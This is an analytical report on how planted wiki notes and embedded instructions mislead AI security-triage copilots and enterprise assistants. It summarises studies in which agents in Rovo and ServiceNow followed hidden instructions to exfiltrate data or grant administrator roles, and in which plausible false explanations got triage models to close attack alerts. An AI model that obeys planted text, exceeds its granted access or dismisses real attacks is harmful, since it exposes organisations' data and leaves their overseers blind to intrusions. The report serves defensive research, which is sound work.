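The search for an alert usually includes the machine's name, and few pages in a wiki contain any particular machine's name. This gives those pages a large advantage under BM25, a standard method for scoring keyword matches. BM25 gives each word in the query a weight for its rarity:

weight = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Here N is the number of pages and n is the number of pages that contain the word. In a wiki of 50,000 pages, a hostname that appears on 2 pages has a weight of about 9.9. A word that appears on 20,000 pages, as "server" might, has a weight of about 0.9, so the hostname counts almost eleven times as much.

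BM25 then multiplies each weight by a factor that grows as a page repeats the word, but levels off. With a common setting, the factor is 1 for a single mention on a page of average length, and repetition can't raise it above 2.2. A common word can therefore add at most about 2 points to a page's score. A page that never mentions the hostname would need at least five such words, each repeated many times, to match a page that mentions the hostname once.

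The two pages with the hostname will therefore normally rank first, whatever the other 49,998 contain. If the intruder edited one of those two pages, the search will probably retrieve the note, provided the passage containing it also names the server. A bigger wiki offers no protection, because the hostname's weight rises to about 12.2 if the wiki has 500,000 pages and still only two contain the hostname.

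This calculation assumes that the index treats the hostname as one word. Some software splits names at hyphens into pieces that may be common. Systems that search only by similarity of meaning don't use BM25, and they can handle arbitrary machine names badly because those names were rare or absent in the training data of the model that compares texts. Many systems combine both methods.

Thornton recommends combining search by meaning with BM25, a form of keyword search, as a first line of defence. He has good evidence that this works against the attack he tested. In a collection of 67,941 security questions and answers, he planted 50 pairs of documents that a program had tuned to match a target question in meaning. A search by meaning alone put both documents of a pair in the top five in 19 of the 50 attempts. When he added BM25, this never happened. Pairs tuned for both kinds of search still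 got through in 20% to 44% of attempts, although he ran that test on a sample of only 2,000 documents.

 

But combined search is a weaker defence against a plainly written planted note than against text that a program has tuned to match a question's meaning. The tuned text may lack the question's rare words, but a plain note about a server naturally contains the server's name, so adding BM25 probably makes the note easier to find.

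The false note may also have no correct text to compete with. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, adding correct texts cut the attack's success rate to 3%, but staff write down exceptions and rarely record that a server does *not* normally set off a certain alert. In the payroll example, the original page gave only the server's owner and purpose, so nothing in the wiki would contradict the false sentence.

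### A false sales report in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested Copilot for Microsoft 365, which companies use every day. The team, from the University of Texas at Austin and the security company Symmetry Systems, stored documents in SharePoint and asked Copilot about them. Their attacker is an employee who can create a document and share it with a colleague, but who needs no access to the colleague's other files.

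In the researchers' main example, a saleswoman wants her company to pull out of a profitable region. Her manager's report shows rising sales, and she shares a false one that shows them falling. When a director asked about sales, Copilot presented the opposite conclusions of both reports and linked to each. The researchers call this a failed attack because the director would probably notice the conflict.

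The attack succeeded when the false report also contained an instruction for Copilot. Copilot then used only the false report and never mentioned the true one. Other instructions made Copilot leave out the link to its source or refuse to answer.

Of these product tests, the failed attempt most closely resembles a planted note, and its result is mildly encouraging. But the failure depended on a true report that contradicted the false one, and on a person who read the answer. If a triage tool finds a planted note and nothing that contradicts it, the tool has no conflict to show and must still give a verdict.

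When the researchers ran each attack separately, Copilot took between 74 seconds and 12 minutes to reflect the planted documents, taking longer when more documents covered the subject. After they deleted a false report, Copilot kept using it for about 42 seconds. When they removed the false text but kept the document, Copilot kept using the text for about 74 seconds. Copilot still linked to the deleted report, but the link was dead, so a reader couldn't check the source.

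In the published example of this, Copilot gave only the false figures, although the report contained no embedded instruction. This is hard to reconcile with the failed attempt, in which Copilot showed both versions. The paper prints only one answer for each case, so it is unclear how often Copilot would have shown both.

These results apply to Copilot as it was in 2024, and it may no longer behave this way. A company can check the deletion delay by sharing a harmless test document, asking Copilot about it, deleting it and repeating the question. A delay of a minute matters little in practice compared with the hours that Copilot Studio's copies can be out of date.

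### Instructions hidden in files and tickets

The most recent product test concerns Rovo, Atlassian's assistant for Jira and Confluence. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published on 5 August 2026, describes a user who uploads a file from the internet and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo organises them, but it also follows an instruction hidden in the file and sends the contents of tickets and wiki pages to the attacker's website without asking for approval. This happened even when the organisation had switched off web search, and a user who reopened the chat later would see nothing unusual.

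PromptArmor says such an instruction could also be in support tickets or connectors, but it demonstrated the attack with an uploaded file. The company sells monitoring of suppliers' AI features, so it benefits from publicity about such flaws. It reported this flaw to Atlassian on 23 May. Atlassian thanked it and assigned a case number two days later, but had sent nothing more by the day of publication, when Rovo was still vulnerable.

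Atlassian fixed a different Rovo flaw on 8 July, The Hacker News (2026) reports. That flaw let an attacker give Rovo instructions when a user clicked a prepared link. Customers had no patch to install for PromptArmor's attack, and their main option was to restrict which apps and groups could use Rovo.

AppOmni, a company that secures business software, tested the agents in ServiceNow's Now Assist using an account that could open tickets but couldn't read other people's. Its researcher put an instruction in a new ticket. When an administrator had an agent work on that ticket, the agent called on a second agent that could edit records, and the second agent copied text from a restricted ticket into the researcher's ticket. In other tests, an agent gave a malicious user the administrator role. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

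The agents could do this because they normally work with the rights of the person who starts the task, regardless of who wrote the ticket. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) reported the findings in November and quoted the researcher as saying that this "isn't a bug in the AI". AppOmni, which sells a product that monitors such agents, advises customers to require approval for powerful actions and to keep agents with different duties in separate teams.

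The ServiceNow test also suggests that a list of people with edit rights may not include everyone who could plant a note in an operational document. If an agent can edit records on behalf of an administrator, someone who can only open a ticket may be able to use the agent to change records that their own account can't.

Two earlier demonstrations had similar results. Gojsalić (2024), in *RAG Poisoning in enterprise knowledge sources*, describes an employee who adds an instruction to a Confluence page so that an assistant leaks a colleague's confidential data. His company, SplxAI, reports that its testing tool carried out this scenario. Willison summarises an attack that the security company Cato demonstrated in June 2025. An outsider submits a support ticket containing instructions, and when an employee uses an AI tool on the ticket, the tool follows them with the employee's access rights.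 The outsider can then obtain or alter internal data.

### Stolen data, unauthorised actions and false answers

The table sorts the tests by what the attacker achieved.

| Outcome | Test | System | What the attacker planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen data | PromptArmor | Atlassian Rovo | Embedded instruction in a file |
| Stolen data | Gojsalić | Assistant connected to Confluence | Embedded instruction in a wiki page |
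| Stolen or altered data | Cato, summarised by Willison | AI tool connected to Atlassian | Embedded instruction in a support ticket |
| Unauthorised action and stolen data | AppOmni | ServiceNow Now Assist | Embedded instruction in a ticket |
| False answer | RoyChowdhury and colleagues | Microsoft 365 Copilot | False report with an embedded instruction |
| False answer, briefly after deletion | RoyChowdhury and colleagues | Microsoft 365 Copilot | False report |
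| True and false versions side by side | RoyChowdhury and colleagues | Microsoft 365 Copilot | False report |
| False answer | Zou and colleagues; Dahal and Xiong | Research systems | False statements |
| Dangerous advice | Thornton | Research system with five models | Pairs of documents with harmful advice |

Most of the product demonstrations use an embedded instruction to steal data. They show that text from a ticket, page or file can reach the model and that the model may act on it, but not that a copilot would accept a false note about an alert, since a model can be good at ignoring commands in documents and still accept the claims in them.

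The remedies differ as well. If Atlassian stopped Rovo from sending data to unknown websites, PromptArmor's attack would fail, but a false sentence in Confluence would be just as likely to mislead. Requiring a person to approve powerful actions would have stopped AppOmni's agents, but it would help against a planted note only if the person approving a closure checked the evidence behind it.

Most of these demonstrations involve data theft, perhaps partly because it is easy to prove. A researcher can show a secret arriving on an outside server, but proving that a planted document caused a false answer requires comparing it with the assistant's answer without that document. Among the product tests, only *ConfusedPilot* examined false answers, and it used questions about sales figures. Tests that give false claims to security and operations agents are a better guide to triage.

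## When does a model believe a false operational note?

A model usually rejects a false note when it has evidence against it, and usually accepts one when it has nothing to check it against. Models now mostly ignore blunt commands in documents and logs, but plausible explanations still mislead them fairly often. The tests behind these findings used one runbook, simulated logs, a database of program code and public write-ups about security flaws. None of them involved planting a note in a company wiki and then giving a triage copilot a real attack alert with telemetry, so applying the findings to that case is an inference.

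### Commands in runbooks and logs

In one test, a model did not follow a command planted in a runbook. *TriFleetRCA* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) describes an assistant that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across a group of machines. The researchers caused four kinds of fault on a live cluster, such as a program running out of memory, and had Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, find the cause from logs, system records and runbooks. One runbook contained a command to ignore the model's instructions and delete the part of the cluster that held the application. The researchers switched off the filter that normally blocks such text in 20 of the 100 analyses, and the model never recommended the deletion.

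With no failures in 20 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 17%. The runs also covered only four faults, each repeated five times with the same runbook, so they provide less information than 20 separate cases would.

The result is weak evidence about planted notes, because the runbook contained a drastic command in emphatic wording and the logs in the prompt indicated a different cause. A false note about the payroll server would contain no command and might contradict very little else in the prompt. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their result covers only one attack and one model.

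An accident during development comes closer to that situation. An early version of the assistant often lacked the information to explain why a program had stopped. Kubernetes had killed the program for using too much memory, but the prompt left out the field that recorded this, so the model attributed the failure to repeated crashes, with a confidence of 0.8. Adding the field fixed the error. Patel and colleagues found that the model reported high confidence with or without the decisive evidence. A copilot that lacks the evidence to refute a note may therefore express no doubt about it.

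Commands in logs were about as ineffective. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale compared the same simulated alerts with and without commands in fields that an attacker can write, such as command lines. When half of these fields contained a command, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small Google model, saw the commands in 13 cases and the larger Gemini 4 saw them in seven. Neither closed a case because of them. When every writable field of the attack's own events contained a command, flash-lite closed one case because of the commands but kept open three it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none and tended to call those cases malicious.

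Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, got the same result with GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model. They put direct commands into 120 attack records, and the model labelled none of the records harmless. Their simulator, built from earlier research on such attacks, predicted a 92% success rate. Old results about commands are evidently a poor guide to newer models.

### Plausible explanations

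False explanations worked better. In a second test, Canale had a model play the attacker. This model wrote text into fields of the attack's own events, saw only whether the triage model closed the case, and tried again if the case stayed open. The texts that worked made the activity sound like authorised or routine work and gave no instructions.

| Triage model | Attack cases | Closed with no added text | Of the rest, closed at the first attempt | Within four attempts | Within eight attempts |
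|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 46 | 19 | 22% | 37% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 | 28 | 4 | 17% | 17% | Not tested |

The first attempt deceived flash-lite in six of 27 cases and Gemini 4 in four of 24. With so few cases, the true rates could be anywhere from 9% to 42% for flash-lite and from 5% to 37% for Gemini 4, so the test doesn't show that the larger model is harder to deceive at the first attempt. It does suggest that repeated attempts work less well against Gemini 4 than against flash-lite.

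Some of flash-lite's later closures may be due to chance. In the earlier test with commands, Canale put the background rate of changed verdicts at about 10%. If every new text had an independent 10% chance of getting a case closed, regardless of its content, 57% of cases would be closed within eight attempts, almost exactly the measured figure. But only 10% would be closed at the first attempt, and flash-lite closed 22%, so the content probably did matter there. This comparison is rough because attempts on the same case are not independent.

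The first-attempt figure is more relevant for a wiki, because an intruder who edits a page normally can't see the copilot's verdict, and each new version leaves another entry in the page history. Failed attempts were also conspicuous, since the model called the case malicious in more than 80% of all attempts.

However, text that deceives one model can deceive another. Canale replayed the attacker's texts against a third model, a small Qwen trained on labelled alerts. It closed five of 34 attack cases when nobody had added text, and 11 when the attacker could choose the most effective text for each case. Eleven is a best case for the attacker, because an intruder who can't see the verdicts couldn't choose as well.

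These results come from logs, so applying them to wikis is an inference, and models could believe a false wiki note either more or less readily. Canale's prompt told the models to treat every field as untrusted data, whereas a copilot usually receives a runbook or wiki page as guidance, which should make a false explanation there more persuasive. But the text in a log is attached to the event it explains, while the author of a wiki note has to predict what the alert will look like.

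False claims of authority also often worked in Pandey and Bhujang's test. When an attack record contained a claim to come from the security team, GPT-4o mini labelled 68% of the records harmless under a plain prompt, and between 15% and 33% under the three defences tested. These claims combined a false statement with an embedded instruction on what to answer.

The same claims affected written summaries in a less visible way. Under the plain prompt, only 7% of summaries called the record harmless outright, but 49% accepted the claim, left out the attack or played it down. Such a summary could mislead an analyst who reads nothing else, even though the copilot never returned a false verdict. Pandey and Bhujang used synthetic logs and a single model, so the exact rates may not apply to current products.

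### Direct and open questions

*Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested false records that contained no instructions. The models queried a database that maps a large body of code, including which function calls which. The researchers had added a record of a function that supposedly cleans user input, but the code had no such function. They then asked the models whether the code was protected against SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in user input.

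The researchers ran nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 30 times each. One run timed out, and in the other 269 the model accepted the false record. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included caveats in six of its answers, but the researchers counted these as acceptances because the conclusion was still wrong. If those six weren't counted as acceptances, that model's acceptance rate would be 80%. When the database contained no false record, the agent correctly said that it couldn't confirm any protection.

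Acceptance depended heavily on the wording of the question. When the researchers dropped the yes-or-no question and asked three of the models to analyse the security of the code, acceptance fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models wrote longer analyses and gave less definite answers.

Alert triage is closer to the direct question, because the copilot has to decide whether an alert is real. But some triage tools can also answer "inconclusive", and a copilot can usually consult telemetry, whereas the models in the main test had only the database. So neither the 100% nor the 3% is an estimate of how often a copilot would accept a planted note.

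Three further results from Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues bear on wikis:

- The more ordinary a false record looked, the more often models accepted it. Three models accepted none of the crudely suspicious records, between 15% and 32% of those with smaller inconsistencies, and all of those that fitted the rest of the database. An insider who writes such pages every week would find it easy to write one that fits.
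- GPT-5.1 accepted the false record in none of its runs when the researchers pasted it into the user's message, but in all of them when it came back from a tool. A company that tests its copilot by pasting a false note into the chat could therefore conclude that it is safe when it isn't.
- When the researchers altered an existing record instead of adding one, three models accepted the change in 97% to 100% of runs, even when they could see the record before and after. They took the change for a normal update, which most changes are.

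Models resisted one kind of false record, accepting plainly insecure code in at most 20% of runs when the database presented it as the company's established pattern. They had learned from their training data that such code is dangerous, so they could reject it without a second source.

### Three levels of checkability

Park, Choi and Nam (2026) offer an explanation for this pattern in *Poisoned Playbooks*. They studied agents that look for ways to exploit software flaws, as attackers and penetration testers do. But these agents consult write-ups about flaws much as a copilot consults runbooks. They added false write-ups to a collection of 8,651 and checked whether the agent's strategy came to depend on a claim found only in a false write-up. A typical false claim was that some protection made a real flaw impossible to exploit.

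When no correct write-up contradicted the false claim, Claude adopted it in all five practice problems it was given from hacking competitions, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro adopted it in all nine of theirs. The researchers then tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 real flaws. It rejected the false claims about three famous ones, including the extensively documented Log4Shell, but accepted those about seven of the eight disclosed after its training data ended. The eighth was a flaw in the database program Redis. An earlier model had accepted the false claim about it, but Opus 4.6 rejected the claim because of what it knew about Redis.

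Park and colleagues sort claims by what the agent could use to refute them. Let c be the claim, S the evidence the agent can see and K the knowledge the model has from training. The level of the claim is then

L(c; S, K) = 1, if S is enough to confirm or refute c

L(c; S, K) = 2, if S is not enough but K allows a reliable judgement of c

L(c; S, K) = 3, otherwise

Agents nearly always rejected false claims at level 1 and nearly always accepted them at level 3. At level 2, whether they accepted the claims depended on the model.

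The fit is partly circular. Park and colleagues assigned the real flaws to levels using the available evidence and the models' behaviour, so a claim that a model accepted was more likely to end up at level 3. A stricter test would have people assign the levels before any model runs. There are also few cases. Still, the database test gives the idea some independent support, because models rejected insecure code that they could judge from training and accepted a function whose existence they couldn't check.

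The levels describe what an agent could check, but agents check less than that. In Park and colleagues' tests, no agent tried to settle a level 3 claim by, for example, finding a program's exact version or running an experiment. In one competition problem, all three models adopted a false claim when there was no competing write-up. In a full run with tools, the agent rejected the same claim after coming across program code that contradicted it.

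### Three notes about one server

For a triage copilot, S is the telemetry and other records it can query, and K is its general knowledge of software and attacks. Suppose the payroll server's wiki page contains one of three false statements.

**"This host alerts every night."** The copilot can check this claim against the alert history, which an ordinary employee's account can't normally change, so the claim is at level 1. If the history shows no such alert in the past 14 nights, the note is almost certainly wrong. Even if the host had only a 50% chance of alerting each night, the chance of 14 quiet nights in a row would be about 1 in 16,000.

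A match proves less than a mismatch, because it confirms only that the server often raises this alert, not that the earlier alerts were harmless or that tonight's has the same cause. Some of those earlier alerts may even come from the same intrusion. The copilot therefore has to compare the program, account and source of tonight's activity with the earlier ones. The claim is at level 1 only if the copilot can query the history, and at level 3 if it receives just the alert and a few retrieved passages.

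An intruder may write "Approved under change ticket X" in a note. A change ticket is the record in which staff request and approve planned work on a system. A copilot without access to these tickets cannot check the claim. If it has access, the formula puts the claim at level 1. That is too generous because the formula doesn't account for who can write to S, and someone who can edit the wiki may also be able to open a ticket.

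The check is more reliable when the copilot reads the ticket's approval record rather than its description, because in many companies any employee can write the description but only certain people can record an approval. A genuine approval may be for a different server or week, so the copilot also has to compare those details with the alert.

Finding no such ticket should count heavily against the note, but a model may explain the absence away. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues let an agent search work items, the records developers use to track tasks, for any trace of the invented function. The agent found none, reasoned that not every code change has a work item, and kept its wrong conclusion.

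The claim **"The owner confirmed this is a test"** is at level 3. No log records a private conversation, and an authorised security test is supposed to resemble an attack, so the telemetry may fit a test and a real attack equally well. Unusual details, such as a login from a country where the company has no testers, could make the claim less believable but couldn't refute it. The only way to settle it is to ask the owner.

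Level 2 covers claims about widely used products. If the note said that a well-known backup program normally reads LSASS memory, a model that knows the program might recognise this as false without any local evidence.

### Why general knowledge doesn't help with local facts

A stronger model is more likely to catch the false claim about the backup program. That advantage doesn't extend to the other three notes, because its training data contain nothing about this company's payroll server.

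In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) measured how much difference a model's own knowledge makes. They gave six models questions about news events, each with a passage that supported a false answer. Some events happened before the models' training data ended and others after. The prompt allowed the models to use their own knowledge as well as the passage and told them to give the answer they believed. In a separate run, the passages were true.

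| Model | False answer accepted, earlier events | False answer accepted, later events | Correct answer from a true passage, later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% | 86.9% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 88.8% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 94.1% | 86.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not tested | 71.6% | 71.6% |

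GPT-5.1 could answer 78% of the earlier questions without a passage, which explains much of its resistance to false passages. No model could answer more than 10% of the questions about later events without a passage, and on these GPT-5.1 accepted false answers about as readily as the weaker models. The two sets of questions also differ in subject and difficulty, so prior knowledge may not explain the whole difference in GPT-5.1's resistance.

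A false note about a private server is hard for a model to judge for the same reason as a false passage about an event after its training: its training data doesn't cover the subject. Events eventually enter the training data of newer models, so a newer model may easily judge a claim that an older one couldn't. Details of how a payroll server behaves usually don't enter any model's training data, unless the company trains a model on its own records.

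Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more suspicious of everything. It accepted the fewest false answers about later events, but it also made the least use of true passages. Without independent evidence, a model can become more sceptical in general, but it can't single out the false passages.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) treats the choice between a document and the model's own knowledge as a problem in Bayesian probability. Applied to a note, the rule is

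odds that the note is false, given the evidence = prior odds × P(evidence | false) / P(evidence | true)

The prior odds that a note is false depend on how often documents in that organisation are wrong. Suppose 5% of the notes about alerts are false, either because somebody planted them or because they are out of date. The prior odds are then 1 to 19. If the model knows nothing that bears on the note, the evidence is equally likely whether the note is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 5%. Even a more capable model that calculates perfectly gets 5%. It is therefore reasonable to accept an average note, and the intruder takes advantage of that.

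Now suppose that the copilot queries the alert history and finds none of the nightly alerts that the note describes. If that result is 50 times as likely when the note is false as when it is true, the odds that the note is false become 50 to 19, or a 72% chance. A stronger model may well be more likely to run this query, or to notice that the program in the process record isn't the one the note describes, but this helps only when there is such evidence to find.

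The average can also be a poor starting point, because an intruder chooses which note to falsify and then sets off the alert that the note explains. Far more than 5% of the notes that copilots retrieve during real attacks could be false.

A prompt can lead a model to accept a false passage even when it knows the correct answer. Lai and Huang also tried a prompt that told models to check whether the passage was trustworthy, but to answer only from the passage or not at all. For the earlier events, this prompt raised acceptance of false answers from 42.7% to 74.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 33.9% to 87.0% for o4-mini. Most of the new false answers replaced correct ones. For a batch of later events, telling five models to prioritize the passage, without asking them to check it, raised acceptance to about 97% in all five.

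Elastic's instruction to treat closure reasons as the truth is of the same kind. Its effect when a closure reason is false is unknown, but the results from Lai and Huang suggest that it may keep the model from raising doubts it otherwise would.

### When only one page covers the subject

Park and colleagues use the term "information monopoly" for cases where a false document is the agent's only source on a subject. Agents consistently accepted level 3 claims under a full monopoly, accepted them less often when other sources competed, and rejected them when strong evidence contradicted them. To create a monopoly, the researchers chose problems documented mostly in Korean and, where necessary, withheld the correct write-ups.

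The same condition often arises in a company wiki without anyone arranging it, because a payroll server may have only one page and a few old tickets.

A second source helps mainly because it can reveal a disagreement. If two pages say different things about the same server, at least one is wrong, and the model has a reason to look further even if it can't tell which. When Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues let three models search the source code as well as the database, the code search found no trace of the invented function. Two of the models then never accepted the false record, and the third accepted it in two of eight valid runs. The models usually pointed out the contradiction and recommended an investigation.

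Missing work items hadn't had that effect, although they also suggested that the function was invented. This is probably because a function that exists must be in the source code, but might never be mentioned in a work item. Similarly, for a triage copilot, real nightly alerts must appear in the alert history, but a second wiki page might not mention them. Their absence from the history is therefore stronger evidence that a note about them is false.

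Several pages can also come from a single source, as when a search returns a false note along with ticket closure reasons that repeat it. A copy reads the same whether the original is true or false, so its ratio in the formula is 1 and it should add nothing. A model can discount the copies only if it can tell that the passages come from the same source.

A sensible rule for closing alerts can make a lone false note more influential. The agent that Tsegai and colleagues built to fix earlier designs may not close an alert just because its searches found no related threats. It should also have evidence of a harmless explanation, or the alert's own data should show no sign of an attacker. Tsegai and colleagues didn't test this rule against false documents, and a planted note can supply the harmless explanation. In the payroll example, the alert's own data look like an attack, so a copilot under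 this rule would have to escalate unless it found such an explanation. If the rule accepts a wiki page as evidence, the false note could be enough to close the case.

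## Are planted notes more dangerous to copilots than to human analysts?

A planted note can fool both human analysts and copilots. It is unclear which it would fool more often, because no published study appears to have given both the same planted notes about the same alerts. Separate studies of people and of copilots suggest that a copilot will read the note far more often than an analyst, but that a well-designed copilot will also check it more often. The clearest extra danger with copilots is that one may repeat the same mistake on every alert the note covers.

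Copilots may be more at risk because they may retrieve a planted note for every matching alert, at any hour, and apply it the same way each time. A copilot may also receive the passage without the author's name or the date, has no colleagues who remember the server, and can repeat the claim in a confident summary. But tired analysts trust runbooks too, and a copilot can query telemetry for every alert, a check that bored analysts may skip. Its citations can also show afterwards which page misled it.

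The nearest direct comparison comes from general fact-checking. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) describes documents that people could easily recognise as misleading but that led every retrieval system tested to a wrong answer. Other documents were hard even for the human annotators. So people would probably spot some false notes that models miss, but checking a public claim is very different from working through an alert queue at night.

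### How often each reader sees the note

Analysts don't read the wiki for every alert. According to *Toss If Perishable* (2026), an ethnographic study of analyst training, all analysts refer to playbooks, but senior ones rely on them less than beginners do. Nobody seems to have measured how often an analyst opens a particular server's page during triage.

People can also miss written context that is readily available. Moosmann and colleagues gave 12 analysts their usual tools and 30 minutes for six cases. The analysts often complained afterwards that information was missing, but nearly everything they asked for, such as a machine's role or the owner of an address, was in the logs or the asset database.

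In one of those cases, a firewall rule for developers explained four alerts. Eleven analysts correctly called the alerts harmless, but only one gave the right reason, and some said the activity had felt normal. An analyst who judges alerts this way may never see a planted note, but could also dismiss alerts from a real attack that looks familiar, even if no note was planted.

A copilot that searches internal documents automatically is more exposed to planted notes than a human analyst, who may skip the search when an alert feels normal. This argument is weaker for a product like Microsoft Security Copilot, where an analyst still has to ask for the index to be used.

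### Colleagues and unwritten knowledge

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres, before language models entered this work. One security chief described an analyst who turns round and asks the manager three feet away. In the payroll example, a colleague might remember that the server has never raised this alert before. The analyst may also see the wiki page's author and date, which the passage given to a copilot may not include.

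But colleagues don't always know the answer. Another analyst in that study saw a huge amount of unusual network traffic, and the networking team at the next desks couldn't explain it. It came from a new security tool that nobody had told the analysts about. The analyst would probably have welcomed a planted note with a plausible explanation.

Human analysts can also dismiss a real attack when no one has planted a note. A lead analyst at one security operations centre told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99% of its alarms were false, and the researchers warn that so many alarms make people stop responding. Their example is the 2013 breach at the American retailer Target, where a detection tool found the malware and the team in Bangalore escalated the alarm, but the team in Minneapolis took no action.

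More recent studies confirm that much local knowledge is still unwritten. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe working as entry-level analysts in a university's security centre, where colleagues relied on undocumented knowledge. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. Most rejected language models for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis, and participants complained that the models lacked knowledge specific to their organisation.

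Copilots are at a disadvantage because a planted note may be the only local knowledge they have about a server. Writing more down would help, but it would also make verdicts depend more on documents an intruder might be able to edit.

### Whether the reader checks

The best argument for copilots is that they can check the telemetry every time, but access to telemetry isn't enough. When Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou tested their assistant on eight real tickets, one alert reported a possible SQL injection disguised with a function called REVERSE. The assistant relied on the alert's description and the outside address's bad reputation, called the traffic malicious and recommended isolating the machine.

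An analyst then told the assistant to look at the actual traffic. It found a request for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name and changed its verdict to a likely false alarm. It could have checked this from the start. The mistake would have wasted time rather than let an attacker in, but an assistant that accepts an alert's description this readily might accept a wiki note too.

The researchers report that the assistant cut triage time by about 40%, which could leave analysts more time to check its work. But they had built the assistant, and they handled each ticket twice, so the second attempt was easier. Triage with the assistant took 56% less time than triage by hand on the four tickets they handled by hand first, but only 4% less on the four they handled with the assistant first.

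An agent's checks can go wrong when a search returns nothing, because the agent may have searched for the wrong thing. Tsegai and colleagues analysed the traces of 6,235 investigations by five designs of triage agent, with no planted notes, and found that the agents often treated an empty result as reassurance. One design, which chose each search based on the previous result, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records.

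A planted note could make this worse, because finding no signs of an attack would seem to support the note's harmless explanation. But finding nothing counts against the note when the search was for something that must exist if the note is true, as with the nightly alerts discussed earlier.

Four of the five designs also found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though only a dismissal ends the investigation. Asking an agent to review its own decision didn't help. In one design the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and in another it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. The agent that Tsegai and colleagues built to fix these faults averaged 4.8 tool calls before a dismissal and 2.3 before an escalation. So a copilot can be made to check more before it closes an alert, but the common designs don't do so by default.

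Human analysts also stop investigating early. In the study by Moosmann and colleagues, time pressure led analysts to fix on the first clues they found. One analyst finished all six cases in 18 minutes and was very confident, but hadn't looked at details such as addresses and domains.

### When a person reads the copilot's verdict

Many organisations will have a person review the copilot's conclusions, so it matters how well people catch its mistakes. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested this at Microsoft with 167 professional analysts, who each classified 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 52 worked without AI, and another group of 56 saw the verdicts of Microsoft's phishing agent, each with a short justification.

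The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono inserted some. For a malicious email labelled harmless, he borrowed a justification from a harmless email and made sure it didn't obviously conflict with the malicious one. An analyst would see something fairly similar after a planted note had misled a copilot.

| What the analysts saw | With the agent's verdict | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious email, agent wrongly said harmless: analyst missed it | 46% | 17% |
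| Harmless email, agent correctly said harmless: analyst agreed | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless email, agent wrongly said malicious: analyst was also wrong | 54% | 48% |

The false "harmless" verdicts made analysts much more likely to miss an attack, while the false "malicious" verdicts made no clear difference. The analysts had reason to trust the "harmless" verdicts, because Bono had told them that about 95% of these were right. The analysts also cleared more of the emails that really were harmless.

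Signal detection theory separates these two effects. Its measure d′ describes how well someone tells attacks from harmless cases, regardless of how ready they are to raise an alarm:

d′ = z(share of attacks caught) − z(share of harmless cases flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The unaided group caught 83% of the attacks in the first row and flagged 35% of the harmless emails in the second, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. The assisted group caught 54% and flagged 14%, which gives about 1.2. The two groups were almost equally able to tell attacks from harmless emails, so the main effect of a "harmless" verdict was to make people readier to call an email harmless. That helps overall when the agent is usually right, but an intruder who plants a note creates a case where it is wrong.

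The order of the emails may explain part of the gap. The assisted group always saw the false "harmless" verdict among the last 20 emails, after those the agent had flagged, while the unaided group saw the emails in random order.

Bono concludes that analysts should skip the emails the agent calls harmless because they mostly agree with the agent anyway. The product already worked this way at the time. That conclusion is doubtful where someone may be feeding the agent false information, since the reviewers still caught 54% of the wrong verdicts, which would otherwise have been missed.

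Practitioners share the concern about over-reliance. The practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed worried less about false alarms and more about missed attacks as they handed more work to language models. The interviewers did not include data poisoning among the risks they presented, but participants repeatedly brought it up.

A later study by the same university team shows how easily a copilot's text enters the record. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent 14 months in the centre and let experienced analysts use the assistant for the last four. In more than 90% of the cases where they used the assistant, the analysts reused its output in the closing report. They may not have trusted it blindly, because it presented its evidence as a manual investigation would, with screenshots of its lookups, so that they could check it. Nobody deliberately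 gave the assistant false information, so the study can't show how many errors the analysts would have caught.

Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes how summaries turn messy evidence into confident prose, which can then carry a false claim into other tools. Showing the source is of limited help. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI when checking its answer was easy compared with doing the task alone, but could otherwise increase it. A link to the wiki makes it easy to check that the page calls the alert harmless, but doesn't show whether the page is right.

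The same paper reports that people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to make their own decision before seeing it. An analyst could look at the process record and write down a verdict before reading the copilot's summary. This uses up some of the time the copilot saves, so it makes most sense for alerts about important servers.

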